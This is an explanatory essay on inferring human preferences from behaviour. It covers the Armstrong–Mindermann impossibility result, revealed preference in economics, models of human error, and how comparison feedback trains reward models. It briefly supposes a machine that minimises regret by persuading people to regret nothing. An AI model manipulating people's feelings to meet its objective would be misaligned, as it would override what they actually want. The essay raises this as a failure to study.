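The argument about simplicity may seem too broad, because physics has a similar structure and physicists still trust Occam's razor. A complete history of the universe can be split into starting conditions and laws, and some splits are degenerate, such as an empty start with a law that lists everything that happens. A degenerate split does no harm if physicists only want to predict what will happen, but it would mislead them if they asked what would have happened from a different start. The comparison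 therefore gives a reason to hope that simplicity can find the right split in either field, but doesn't show that it does.

Armstrong's point applies only when explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. If a learner considers only a few kinds of planner, their predictions will often differ slightly. More data does help then, although someone has to decide which planners to leave out.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

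One proposal is to count computing time as well as program length. The greedy pair then looks inefficient, because its planner must calculate the reward for every available action, and each calculation runs the viewer's whole policy. Choosing among fifty actions takes fifty runs. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann try adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the program's length. Neither version rules out the indifferent pair, because its planner doesn't use the reward and runs the policy only once.

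They defend the greedy pair by letting the planner read the reward function's code. If the code runs the policy and gives 1 when the action matches, the planner skips the search, runs the policy once and takes the action it gives. They only sketch this proof, and a critic could refuse the planner access to the code. But the indifferent pair doesn't need that access, and the double negatives add almost no time because they only reverse two signs, so the result still holds when time is counted.

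Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because the greedy planner passes any limit on planners and the zero reward passes any limit on rewards. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann get around this requirement by dividing the situations by some simple rule and using a different degenerate pair in each part. For instance, the viewer might follow her policy without wanting anything on even dates, and want whatever she does on odd dates. Planner and reward would then each contain about half of her policy.

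The requirement also fails to separate a sensible pair from its double negative, because reversing the signs barely changes the length of either part. Nothing in her behaviour shows that her wants and her errors are equally complicated, so the requirement adds an assumption about people and still does not avoid the result. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most such suggestions they have heard came from a desire to get around the theorem rather than from a principled understanding of planners and rewards.

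### Are modular descriptions shorter?

A commenter on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* argues that preferences could shorten a description of behaviour, just as reusing a piece of code shortens a program. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, nearly all of their movements change direction. A description that separates what each team wants from how it plays can cover both periods, but a list of movements has to describe the second period separately. The commenter concludes that if the idea of preferences helps humans predict one another, it will probably help a machine too.

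This is perhaps the best reason to doubt Conjecture 9, because it explains how the sensible pair could also be the shortest. Armstrong replies that humans already have a theory of mind, which makes some ways of dividing up behaviour easy for them but perhaps not for a machine without one. He accepts that the commenter may be right and thinks the question is worth investigating empirically.

Shorter modules still don't come labelled as beliefs or preferences. Armstrong distinguishes knowing what an agent does, knowing the algorithm inside it, and knowing which parts of that algorithm are its beliefs and preferences. He thinks simplicity is very effective for inferring the algorithm from behaviour, but not for labelling its parts. The hockey program would be just as short if it described teams that want to concede goals but always choose the play that is worst for that aim. Another commenter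 wonders whether any module has to correspond to preferences, since preferences may be something that onlookers calculate from many parts of the agent.

Armstrong proposes building in more of what people mean by words like "preference" and "belief". For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. Each requirement rules out many bad labellings, but a person has to add it explicitly.

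### Goals at which an agent is unusually successful

How far a system pursues a goal is a different question from which goal it pursues, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes clear. Several researchers have nevertheless used success as a guide to what an agent wants. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, did so before the impossibility result appeared, for a theory of ethics in which the satisfaction of preferences is what counts. He needed a way to attribute goals to any physical structure, and he used Bayes' theorem:

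P(goal | structure) ∝ P(structure | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is higher for simpler goals. The term before it is the probability that an approximately rational agent with this goal would choose this structure. It is low if many other structures would serve the goal equally well. For example, disorder increases almost everywhere, so an increase around a structure isn't enough to show that disorder is its goal. The structure would be a very good choice for the goal of behaving exactly as it does, but this goal is complicated, so it starts with a low probability.

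Oesterheld's method can therefore penalise the greedy pair's tailored reward, and it penalises goals that the structure hinders. It can do this because it assumes approximate rationality, which fixes the planner in advance. Oesterheld states this assumption openly and calls the prior probabilities "ultimately subjective".

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways of describing a system. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, but AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go, is easier to describe as an agent because the goal of winning is much shorter to state than the network's weights. They illustrate the method with a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal.

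Their general formula makes the opposite goal possible again, because it gives equal weight to every error rate from 0 to 1 and so allows for agents that almost always choose badly. Suppose a balloon is far away diagonally, so that two of the four directions lead towards it and two lead away. If the triangle's goal is to reach that balloon, the formula gives ten moves towards it a probability of 1 in 11,264, and ten moves away from it the same probability. Limiting the error rate to less than one half would break the tie, but only by assuming that agents mostly do what serves their goals.

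Orseau and colleagues also face a problem when they penalise devices for computing time. Their scheme lets agents work out their best actions without penalty, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals. This may be sensible, but the designer chooses the size of the penalty, and the system's behaviour could not reveal it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, explicitly argues the opposite of Armstrong and Mindermann in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She proposes scoring each candidate goal by taking the length of the shortest program that achieves it at least as well as the agent does, then subtracting the combined length of the descriptions of the goal and the agent's initial beliefs.

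Suppose no program shorter than 10,000 bits can win at chess as often as a certain player, and describing the game and the goal of winning takes 1,000 bits. The goal of winning then scores 9,000, the difference between the two. The goal of making exactly her moves scores about zero, because describing it takes about as many bits as her policy. The goal of losing scores less than zero, because a very short program can lose every game by resigning.

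This removes both the made-to-measure goals and the opposite goals, which simplicity alone could not do. But the score counts success as evidence that a person wanted the result, and a player who wanted to lose and always failed would leave the same record of games as one who wanted to win and always succeeded. So Kosoy's proposal also contains a normative assumption, roughly that people are better at getting what they want than a simple program would be. This assumption is weaker than full rationality and probably true of most of what people do. It is less likely to hold when people make mistakes skilfully, as when the viewer expertly searches for one more clip that she will regret watching.

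Kosoy defends treating people as agents with goals by arguing that anyone who asks whether a machine is good or safe already assumes that people have more or less well-defined values. It is still unclear whether her method can identify those values. She conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour determines its goal, up to differences that don't matter. She has since marked the conjecture as false as stated, but leaves open the possibility that other versions hold. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she also says she expects the version that ignores computing time to be only a toy model.

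Kosoy identifies a further difficulty for a machine meant to help a person and not merely imitate them. The method can presumably infer a person's goal with full accuracy only as the person approaches perfection in pursuing it, and perfect behaviour leaves nothing to improve. If the person is imperfect, errors in the inferred goal might cancel whatever the machine gained by pursuing it more competently. Kosoy suggests giving the machine other advantages over the person, such as more information, more possible actions or faster computation.

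## How do people and economists infer preferences from behaviour anyway?

Oesterheld and Kosoy could rule out the contrary explanations only by assuming something about how well people pursue their goals. Economists have made such assumptions since the 1930s, and most of us make them whenever we guess what a friend would like for dinner. These guesses are often right, but their reliability depends on how accurate the assumptions are.

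### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer choice on what people buy, without reference to what they feel. If a shopper buys soup when she could have afforded salad, she reveals that she prefers soup. This assumes that she always buys what she most prefers among the things she can afford, and that her preferences don't change between purchases.

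Suppose Nina and Omar each have £5 a day to spend in a canteen, and each buys one dish.

| Day | Soup | Salad | Pasta | Nina buys | Omar buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £5 | £4 | £8 | soup | soup |
| Tuesday | £8 | £5 | £4 | salad | salad |
| Wednesday | £4 | £8 | £5 | soup | pasta |

Nina's lunches fit the ranking soup, salad, pasta. No ranking fits Omar's, because his choices go in a circle. He took soup over salad on Monday, salad over pasta on Tuesday and pasta over soup on Wednesday. He can't have been trying to save money either, because he passed up a cheaper dish every day.

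Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that checking for such circles is a complete test of consistency. If a finite list of prices and purchases contains no circle, then some utility function (economists' term for a reward function) exists under which more is better and every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. We can therefore infer a ranking of the dishes from Nina's purchases, but not how much more she likes soup than pasta.

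Passing the test doesn't show that the ranking matches Nina's tastes. If she always bought the affordable dish she liked least, her choices would be just as consistent, and an economist would infer the reverse of her tastes. The late-night viewer would also pass if she chose videos over sleep every night. If someone fails, the test doesn't show which choice, if any, was a mistake. Omar may have slipped on any of the three days, or he may just have grown tired of soup by Wednesday.

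The economist also has to know what was on offer. If the canteen had run out of salad on Monday, Omar's choice of soup would not show that he preferred it to salad, and the circle would disappear. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that wrong assumptions about someone's options can sometimes have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

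### Choices with later consequences

Many choices matter mostly because of what they lead to, and economists need further assumptions to infer preferences from them. Suppose a reader of a serial novel can be in ten situations, and in each she can read on or stop. Her policy consists of ten numbers, the probability of reading on in each situation, but there are twenty unknown rewards, one for each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume they already know the reward for one action in each situation, the "anchor action", which leaves ten unknown rewards. Economists usually also assume that they know how strongly people discount the future, and that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities.

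In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, the researchers anchored their model by giving stopping a reward of zero. This let them separate what a reader gets from the current chapter from what she expects of later ones. This is sensible, but if stopping on a work night also means a proper night's sleep, stopping is worth more on Tuesdays than on Fridays, and the model would make Tuesday's chapters look duller than they are. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Such a model could mislead a publisher who wanted to know what readers would do if Tuesday's chapters came out on Fridays.

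Economists can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the direction of the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. This assumption is reasonable because everyone knows what counts as winning in tennis.

Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which economists estimated a model of this kind on the control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is good evidence that the models capture something stable about how people respond. It doesn't show that people have the preferences in the model, because a model with the opposite preferences, which assumed that people act against them, would have made the same predictions.

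### Setting some choices aside as mistakes

Anyone who wants to advise people, and not just predict what they will do, has to deal with conflicting choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) start from the cautious rule that one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. They treat her choices as the standard of what is good for her and make no claim about preferences hidden behind them.

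By this rule, we can't infer from the late-night viewer's behaviour whether she prefers videos or sleep. At ten in the evening she chooses sleep by leaving her phone in the kitchen, but on nights when she forgets, she chooses videos at midnight. We may still be able to infer that she prefers both to doing her tax return. How often she makes each choice doesn't matter, since a single exception makes the comparison ambiguous.

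Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to set some choices aside as mistakes. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. We don't infer that these visitors want to be run over, because we know that they didn't see the car, and why they didn't. A record of who stepped off the kerb and when would contain neither fact. The economist therefore needs evidence from outside the choice data to justify discarding a choice, such as psychological evidence about what the person noticed or understood.

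The economist may be able to rank the options after discarding some choices, but if he discards the wrong ones, the ranking can come out backwards. The viewer's record favours sleep if he drops her midnight choices, and videos if he drops her ten o'clock ones. He would have a reason to discount some of the midnight choices if he had evidence that she hadn't realised the next clip would start by itself. Evidence that tired people choose badly would help only if somebody had already decided what choosing badly means.

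### Treating errors as random

Roboticists seldom have the evidence to examine each choice individually, so they mostly assume noisy rationality. This treats errors as random slips that cancel out over many observations, so that whatever a person does most often is taken to be what she prefers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, say that this assumption has been very successful in practice, but researchers have begun to encounter its limits. For instance, someone who isn't used to the controls of a robot arm may keep steering it the wrong way, and the robot will infer the wrong goal.

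Slips that have a common cause don't cancel out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Suppose a learner considers two possibilities, that she prefers smoking by one unit or prefers abstaining by one unit, and sets the reliability b to 1. Each cigarette is then 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, times more probable if she prefers smoking. After ten cigarettes, the odds that she prefers smoking have risen by a factor of about 22,000. This is correct if each cigarette is an independent decision. But if one craving causes all ten, the learner gets almost no information from the tenth that it didn't get from the first.

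*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows the same thing with a short-sighted agent in a small grid world that has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The agent looks at most four steps ahead, so it sees only the bottom reward and heads for it. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although the agent never compared them.

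Chan and colleagues also compared learners that correctly modelled the irrationality they observed with learners that always assumed noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality impaired learning far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. Some irrational behaviour was easier to learn from than rational behaviour, provided the learner modelled it correctly. So our ability to describe people's irrationality correctly may matter more than how irrational they are.

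### Giving the errors names

Evans and colleagues use a learner that infers what a person wants together with particular errors the person may make, namely false beliefs and a tendency to make plans and then abandon them.

They explain the abandoned plans by hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of something d days away is divided by 1 + d. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is 55. If the same two sums are due in 30 and 31 days, she prefers the $110, since 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

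In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. If she had wanted the café and planned well, she would have reached it. The learner concludes that Alice is either acting very randomly or didn't foresee her own temptation. If she didn't foresee it, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth, who has similar tastes but knows herself better, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

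Evans and colleagues then showed 50 people three episodes in which someone ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A learner that ignores temptation infers that the person prefers donuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the human judges agreed. The margin of error on the human figure was 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Even so, the judges clearly didn't just count visits, since that would have favoured donuts.

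Other participants, who were told nothing about Alice's tastes or knowledge, wrote their own explanations for her detour. They mentioned temptation less often than the simpler possibilities that she didn't know the nearer shop was open or that she liked the second shop better. The learner gave its highest scores to the same three explanations.

This method can recover preferences that noisy rationality gets backwards, as long as the person's actual errors are on the list. An error left off the list will still look like a preference or like noise. Making the list also means judging what counts as an error. Evans and colleagues take Alice's preferences to be her values before discounting, so they treat the café as what she really wanted and going into the donut shop as giving in. Many of us would agree, but her route doesn't show that they're right. Agreement with human judges shows that the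 learner's assumptions are much like people's, and the researchers call for other ways to evaluate such algorithms.

### How people read one another

The judges' ability to explain Alice's lunch suggests an obvious objection to the impossibility result. People infer what others want from their behaviour all the time. These inferences are useful for predicting what others will do next, and the people concerned often confirm them.

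Armstrong admits that he found his own result counter-intuitive at first. His answer is that evolution has given people a capacity for empathy, which turns someone's behaviour into an estimate of what they want, and a capacity for prediction, which turns the estimate into a forecast of what they will do. Both capacities differ little from person to person. If two observers H and J apply their empathy, E, to the history h of a third person K, they get similar answers. K also gets a similar answer by turning her own empathy on herself, with the advantage of knowing her private deliberations:

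E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h) ≈ E_K(h plus K's own thoughts).

When a woman correctly guesses what her sister wants, she relies on assumptions she already holds, though she may not be aware of them. Her predictions of what her sister will do also come true because the abilities to infer preferences and predict behaviour evolved together.

One reader replied that the same argument would prove that computers have no files. Somebody who simulated every transistor could predict a computer's behaviour perfectly without mentioning files, yet files exist and are useful to talk about. The reader suggested defining a person's values by assuming that her actions serve them better than most possible actions would. That may well be a good definition, but it is also a normative assumption. Armstrong thinks many such disagreements are only about emphasis. He says that nobody can deduce a person's values from her behaviour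 without a normative assumption, and his critics answer that the assumption is obviously true.

The disagreement is more substantial in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong expects these capacities to work only in typical ones, and he counts *Star Trek* as more typical than seventh-century China because its characters are slight variations on modern people. He expects our judgement to start failing if people can rewrite their own minds at will or create strange new beings, such as AIs or mergers of humans and AIs. This is plausible, but it rests on an argument about where the capacities came from, so we can't use it to predict how quickly they fail as situations become stranger.

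De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about inferring preferences in unfamiliar cases. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly values, such as staying healthy, rather than from the cousin's behaviour towards scorpions. On his view, most of what we value is a means to something else we value, so a machine that had learnt some of our values could work out many others.

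In his formula, the value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself, plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes, weighted by what those are worth. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 to 8 per cent. If she doesn't care about the injection itself, being vaccinated is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 to her. An ordinary reward function would record only that she values being vaccinated, not why, so a machine could not use it to infer what she would think of a new flu drug.

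This could greatly reduce the amount of behavioural data a machine needs, and it would apply even to disasters that have never happened. But it doesn't replace the assumptions, and de Font-Reaulx accepts that behaviour is consistent with many different values. If every basic value in his formula changes sign, every derived value changes sign too, so a machine that started with Miriam's preferences reversed would also reverse her preferences about scorpions and catastrophes. The method also requires information about her ultimate ends. We can be fairly sure that she wouldn't want an asteroid to hit her town, because it would destroy so much that she values. It is much harder to derive whether she would want a drug that made her stop caring about her friends, because the drug would change the ends themselves.

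### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

No assumption about human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right assumption leads to nearly the right preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that often it is not guaranteed to. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they are exact opposites.

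One of their theorems concerns every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including noisy rationality. In any such model, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can correspond to a reward function that is almost the opposite of the true one. For example, if the viewer watches on 50.1 per cent of evenings, noisy rationality implies that she prefers videos, but at 49.9 per cent it implies that she prefers sleep. Mistaking one preference for the other does little harm if she is almost indifferent, but a lot if she cares about the outcome and chooses nearly at random.

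Two more theorems cover models that are wrong about how people discount the future or about what their actions lead to. Either error, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate describe as very large. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

Suppose a learner assumes that each step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.9. A woman gains 10 points from each visit to a café. A second reward function adds 9,000 points for entering and subtracts 10,000 for leaving one step later. With a factor of 0.9, these additions cancel exactly, so both reward functions fit her behaviour equally well and the learner may return either. If her actual factor is 0.91, the penalty for leaving is worth 9,100 points when she enters, and the second function scores each visit as a loss of 90. A machine that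 planned with that function and the correct factor would keep her out of a café she likes.

A wrong value for the reliability b doesn't do this damage, because it only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point and adds a more general guarantee. If some reward close to the true one explains the person's behaviour in every environment, then acting on the learned reward in a new environment will work about as well as what the person herself would do there. This guarantee covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her task, but not the smoker, because the reward that best explains her behaviour is far from what she wants.

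Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also find that tiny modelling errors can lead to huge errors in the reward when actions vary continuously, but their construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data. They then prove that such cases can't arise under an extra condition, roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

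expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour,

where c is a positive constant that depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Improving the model of the person then steadily tightens the limit on the error. The condition sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They also tested the idea on ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner inferred the landing pad's position more accurately as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic. They saw no sign of small modelling errors causing huge mistakes.

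These results look contradictory, especially for discounting, where Hong and colleagues prove that a small error has a small effect on behaviour and so, under their condition, on the inferred reward. The results differ mostly because the learners consider different numbers of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward function, and in their experiments only one number was unknown, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate mostly allow any reward function, including the one with 9,000 points for entering a café. They also object that Hong and colleagues' distance measure can place two opposite reward functions close together. But they accept that some of their negative results might not apply to a learner that considers fewer reward functions, if the true one is still among them.

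Narrow questions may therefore be much safer than broad ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which the only unknown is how someone weighs one kind of mistake against another. If a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20 per cent, she counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. Her decisions about patients who are certainly ill or certainly healthy would reveal nothing about this trade-off, so uncertainty makes her preference easier to identify. The paper shows that her preference can be identified even when her decisions aren't optimal, but by Theorem 1 this can't work for every kind of error. If she reads every 10 per cent risk as 20 per cent, an observer who knows the real risks will conclude that she counts a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment.

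## What makes a piece of data a preference label?

An observer could ask the doctor how she weighs missed cases against needless treatments, but her answer would also be behaviour. The policy in Theorem 1 covers everything a person does in every situation, including how she would answer any questionnaire. If this complete policy doesn't determine her preferences, it seems that her answer to one question can't either.

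A preference label consists of a piece of data and an assumption about how that data depends on what the person prefers. Without the assumption, a tick beside "I prefer A" is just more behaviour data. The same is true of a nod. People in most countries nod to mean yes, but Bulgarians traditionally nod to mean no. If a visitor to Sofia offers his host more soup and she nods, he can tell whether she wants it only if he knows which custom she follows.

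Labels are useful because they can let a learner rely on a narrower assumption. To infer the late-night viewer's preferences from her log alone, a learner must assume something about how well she chooses when she is tired and the next clip is already playing. If she also answers a question each morning about whether she would rather have slept, the learner needs to assume only that her answers tend to be true. It can then use the answers to infer what she wants, and the log to infer how well she acts on it.

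### Assuming that people mean what they say

Armstrong works through such a case in *Normative assumptions*, an essay about regret. Someone can get a sword or avoid it, and afterwards says whether they wanted it. Armstrong assumes that people's statements of regret are accurate. If a person avoids the sword and then says they wanted it, he can conclude that they acted against their own preferences.

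The person makes two decisions here, what to do about the sword and what to say about it, and Armstrong agrees that a planner could be good at one and bad at the other and still fit the facts. But such a planner is more complex, because it needs a separate rule for each decision, so a preference for simple explanations now counts against it, especially after several versions of the experiment. Simplicity alone could not separate an explanation from its double negative, but the assumption rules out the double negative, under which everything the person says about their wants is false.

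To check whether statements of regret are accurate, *Normative assumptions* suggests asking people whether the regret that they or others expressed in a given situation was genuine. This helps only if they answer correctly, which is a further assumption, and checking that by asking would require another. Armstrong doesn't claim to escape this regress. Observation can't show a normative assumption to be right or wrong, so he asks whether it gives a good definition of what people want. He also warns that a machine relying on regret alone would merely minimise regret, perhaps by persuading people to regret nothing.

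### The viewer in numbers, continued

The viewer watches on 73 per cent of evenings, so b·d is about 1, where b is how reliably she follows her preference and d is how much she prefers watching to sleeping. Three explanations fit this equally well. A researcher could choose between them by giving her a task in which somebody already knows which option is better, and by how much.

One unit of reward is what a pound is worth to her. The researcher shows her two jars of coins for a second, one containing £2 more than the other, and lets her keep the jar she picks. She picks the fuller jar 88 per cent of the time. The same formula gives 0.88 = 1 / (1 + exp(−2b)), so 2b = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 and b ≈ 1. Since b·d is 1, d is also about 1, so she prefers watching to sleeping by about a pound's worth. The results would have been very different under either of the other two explanations.

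| Explanation of her evenings | b | d | How often she should pick the fuller jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers watching, follows her preference loosely | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Barely prefers watching, follows her preference closely | 10 | 0.1 | almost always |
| Prefers sleep, tends to do the opposite | −1 | −1 | 12% |

This calculation assumes that she wants the money, which is hard to doubt, and that b is the same in both tasks, which is much less certain. If b is 1 for jars and −1 for clips at midnight, she would pick the same jars and watch on the same evenings, even though she would prefer to sleep. The researcher could bring the jars at midnight so that she was equally tired for both tasks, but they would still differ because the clips start playing by themselves.

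Suppose she also says on most mornings that she would rather have slept. If her answers tend to be true, d is negative, but her choices of jar implied it was positive. At least one of the assumptions must be wrong, and more answers or jar choices wouldn't show which. In the sequel about answers and emotions, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong accepts that somebody has to choose how to resolve such inconsistencies, and that different people and cultures would do it very differently.

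### Naming the parts of a mind

Even looking inside the viewer's head may not make these assumptions unnecessary. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes black-box access to an agent's behaviour, white-box access to its algorithm, and structured white-box access, which also tags each module with a label such as "beliefs" or "preferences".

Even with complete access to one level, we can't derive the next. We could tag any module "Tuna" and the agent would work the same way. We could also draw the boundaries so that the beliefs and preferences modules only pass information along, while the module that selects actions contains everything else. This division is nearly the same as the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where the boundaries lie.

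Armstrong therefore argues that people must supply the tags, which he describes as "supervised, not unsupervised learning". They might say that a particular action shows a bias, that sudden changes in preferences come with personal crises, or that a red face and shouting mean anger. In his optimistic scenario, a few such judgements would let an algorithm work out the rest. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that an algorithm could not separate them even with extensive examples.

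Alice is playing poker with Bob and may want his money or a romance with him. Without the tags, her decision to call rules out some combinations of wants and beliefs, but no single want or belief. Asking her may not help because, as Armstrong notes in *Poker example*, people have strong motives to mislead others about both poker and romance.

Her program may be just as ambiguous. In the version that seemed to show that she wants Bob, she calls if her supposed chance of winning is below one half. That number falls as Bob looks more confident. But she may think that he looks confident when he is bluffing. A low number would then mean that she expects his hand to be weak, and with the same code she would be calling to take his money.

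*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that we would have better reason to call the number an estimate of Bob's hand if it changed in the right direction each time he revealed his cards, or if it also reflected Alice's own cards. Such evidence about the mechanism can support a name, but only for someone who already thinks that beliefs should respond to evidence in this way. Even then the rule has exceptions. Armstrong imagines a player whose picture of how a teammate thinks gets worse with every round. Armstrong might still call it a picture of the teammate if she used it whenever she thought about him.

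There may also be no module to tag, if preferences are only something that onlookers calculate. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, accepts that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, and also denies that having certain preferences is a fact about the world. If he is right, a label helps to settle how others should interpret the viewer, rather than measuring something hidden in her brain. An app that acts on her behalf would still need labels, because it must use some interpretation and could easily use a bad one.

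### Feedback as a choice

Besides answering questions, people give feedback by correcting a machine, praising it or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general way to turn such acts into evidence of preference. The learner needs to know which options the person chose from. It also needs a rule, which they call a grounding and write as ψ, that links each option to what the machine would do. Finally, it assumes that the person tends to choose the option that leads to the better result:

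P(c) = exp(b·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(b·r(ψ(c′))), summed over every available option c′.

Here c is the option the person chose, r is the reward function and b is their reliability, as in the viewer's formula. For example, someone who switches a robot off leaves it standing where it is, when she could have done nothing and let it finish what it was doing. The learner can therefore treat this as a comparison in which she preferred the robot to stop.

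Ratings and judgements about mistakes can be treated similarly.

| Label | What the person chose between | What a learner might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | two results | the chosen result is better |
| Correction, such as pushing a robot's arm | all the pushes she could have given | the path after this push is better than the others |
| Instruction | all the instructions she could have given | what fits this instruction is better, on average |
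| Praise or punishment | praising or punishing | whether the robot did better than she expected |
| Rating | the points on a scale | roughly how good the result is |
| "That was a mistake" | calling the act a mistake or not | the act is a poor guide to what she wanted |

Interpreting feedback literally would often be wrong. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted that would have told it to stay still. People also praise and punish a robot relative to their expectations, so they may praise a clumsy robot for work that would disappoint them from a skilled one. Even the type of feedback a person chooses is informative. If she switches a robot off when she could have corrected it, this suggests that she thought switching it off was more appropriate.

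The label "that was a mistake" differs from the others because it concerns the planner. If the viewer says it about last night, a learner can discount her choices that evening as evidence of her preferences, much as Bernheim and Rangel discount the choices of visitors who step into the road after looking the wrong way. She doesn't have to say what she would have preferred, but using the label this way requires assuming that she can recognise her own mistakes.

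Jeon and colleagues also treat ordinary demonstrations as choices among everything the person could have done. Under their formula, labels therefore differ from other behaviour by degree, depending on how confidently someone can supply the missing pieces. In a comparison, both options are on the screen and each leads to itself, so the main remaining assumption is that b is positive. With a night of videos, a learner also has to guess which alternatives the viewer was considering, and may guess wrongly.

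Noisy rationality is also the most common model of human feedback, according to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which likewise excludes a negative b. This is reasonable for someone who has time to compare two answers carefully. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

### What comparisons can and cannot show

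If there are only two options and b is 1, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Developers commonly use it to train reward models for language models, adjusting the scores to make the answers people chose as probable as possible.

Comparisons can include options that a person would never choose for herself. This matters because *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that someone who is gradually learning to act well reveals, in general, only her preferred action in each situation. If a viewer settles on going to bed at eleven, her viewing log will no longer show whether she would rather spend a sleepless night with a film or with short clips, but a researcher can ask her which she prefers.

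However, the formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the result unchanged. The viewer may prefer one clip to another even if she dislikes both. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which learn from comparisons how to rank answers but not what makes an answer good in absolute terms. It adds that labellers weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the model receives only their final choice.

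Ratings can supply the level of reward, which comparisons can't determine. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward r and a spread s around that average. The comparison probabilities stay the same if you add the same number to every r, or multiply every r and s by the same positive number. The paper therefore adds two fixed levels of reward, called anchors, and proves that how often each answer's reward exceeds each anchor determines both r and s.

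Suppose ratings of a clip follow a bell curve, on a scale where 0 is the threshold for "acceptable" and 1 is the threshold for "good". If 50 per cent of raters find the clip good, half the ratings lie above 1, so the average is 1. Suppose also that 84 per cent find it acceptable, so 84 per cent of the ratings lie above 0. In a bell curve, 84 per cent of values lie above the point one standard deviation below the average. That point is therefore 0, and the standard deviation is 1. This calculation works only if the raters agree on what "acceptable" means, which a comparison would not require.

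Labellers can also grade their comparisons, for instance by marking an answer as slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on such grades were less confident when the difference was subtle, and made far fewer high-confidence errors.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score for each option explains all the comparisons, so it can treat Omar's circular preferences among soup, salad and pasta only as a series of mistakes. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people do have circular preferences when different qualities decide different comparisons. Omar might choose by taste on Monday and by how filling a dish is on Wednesday.

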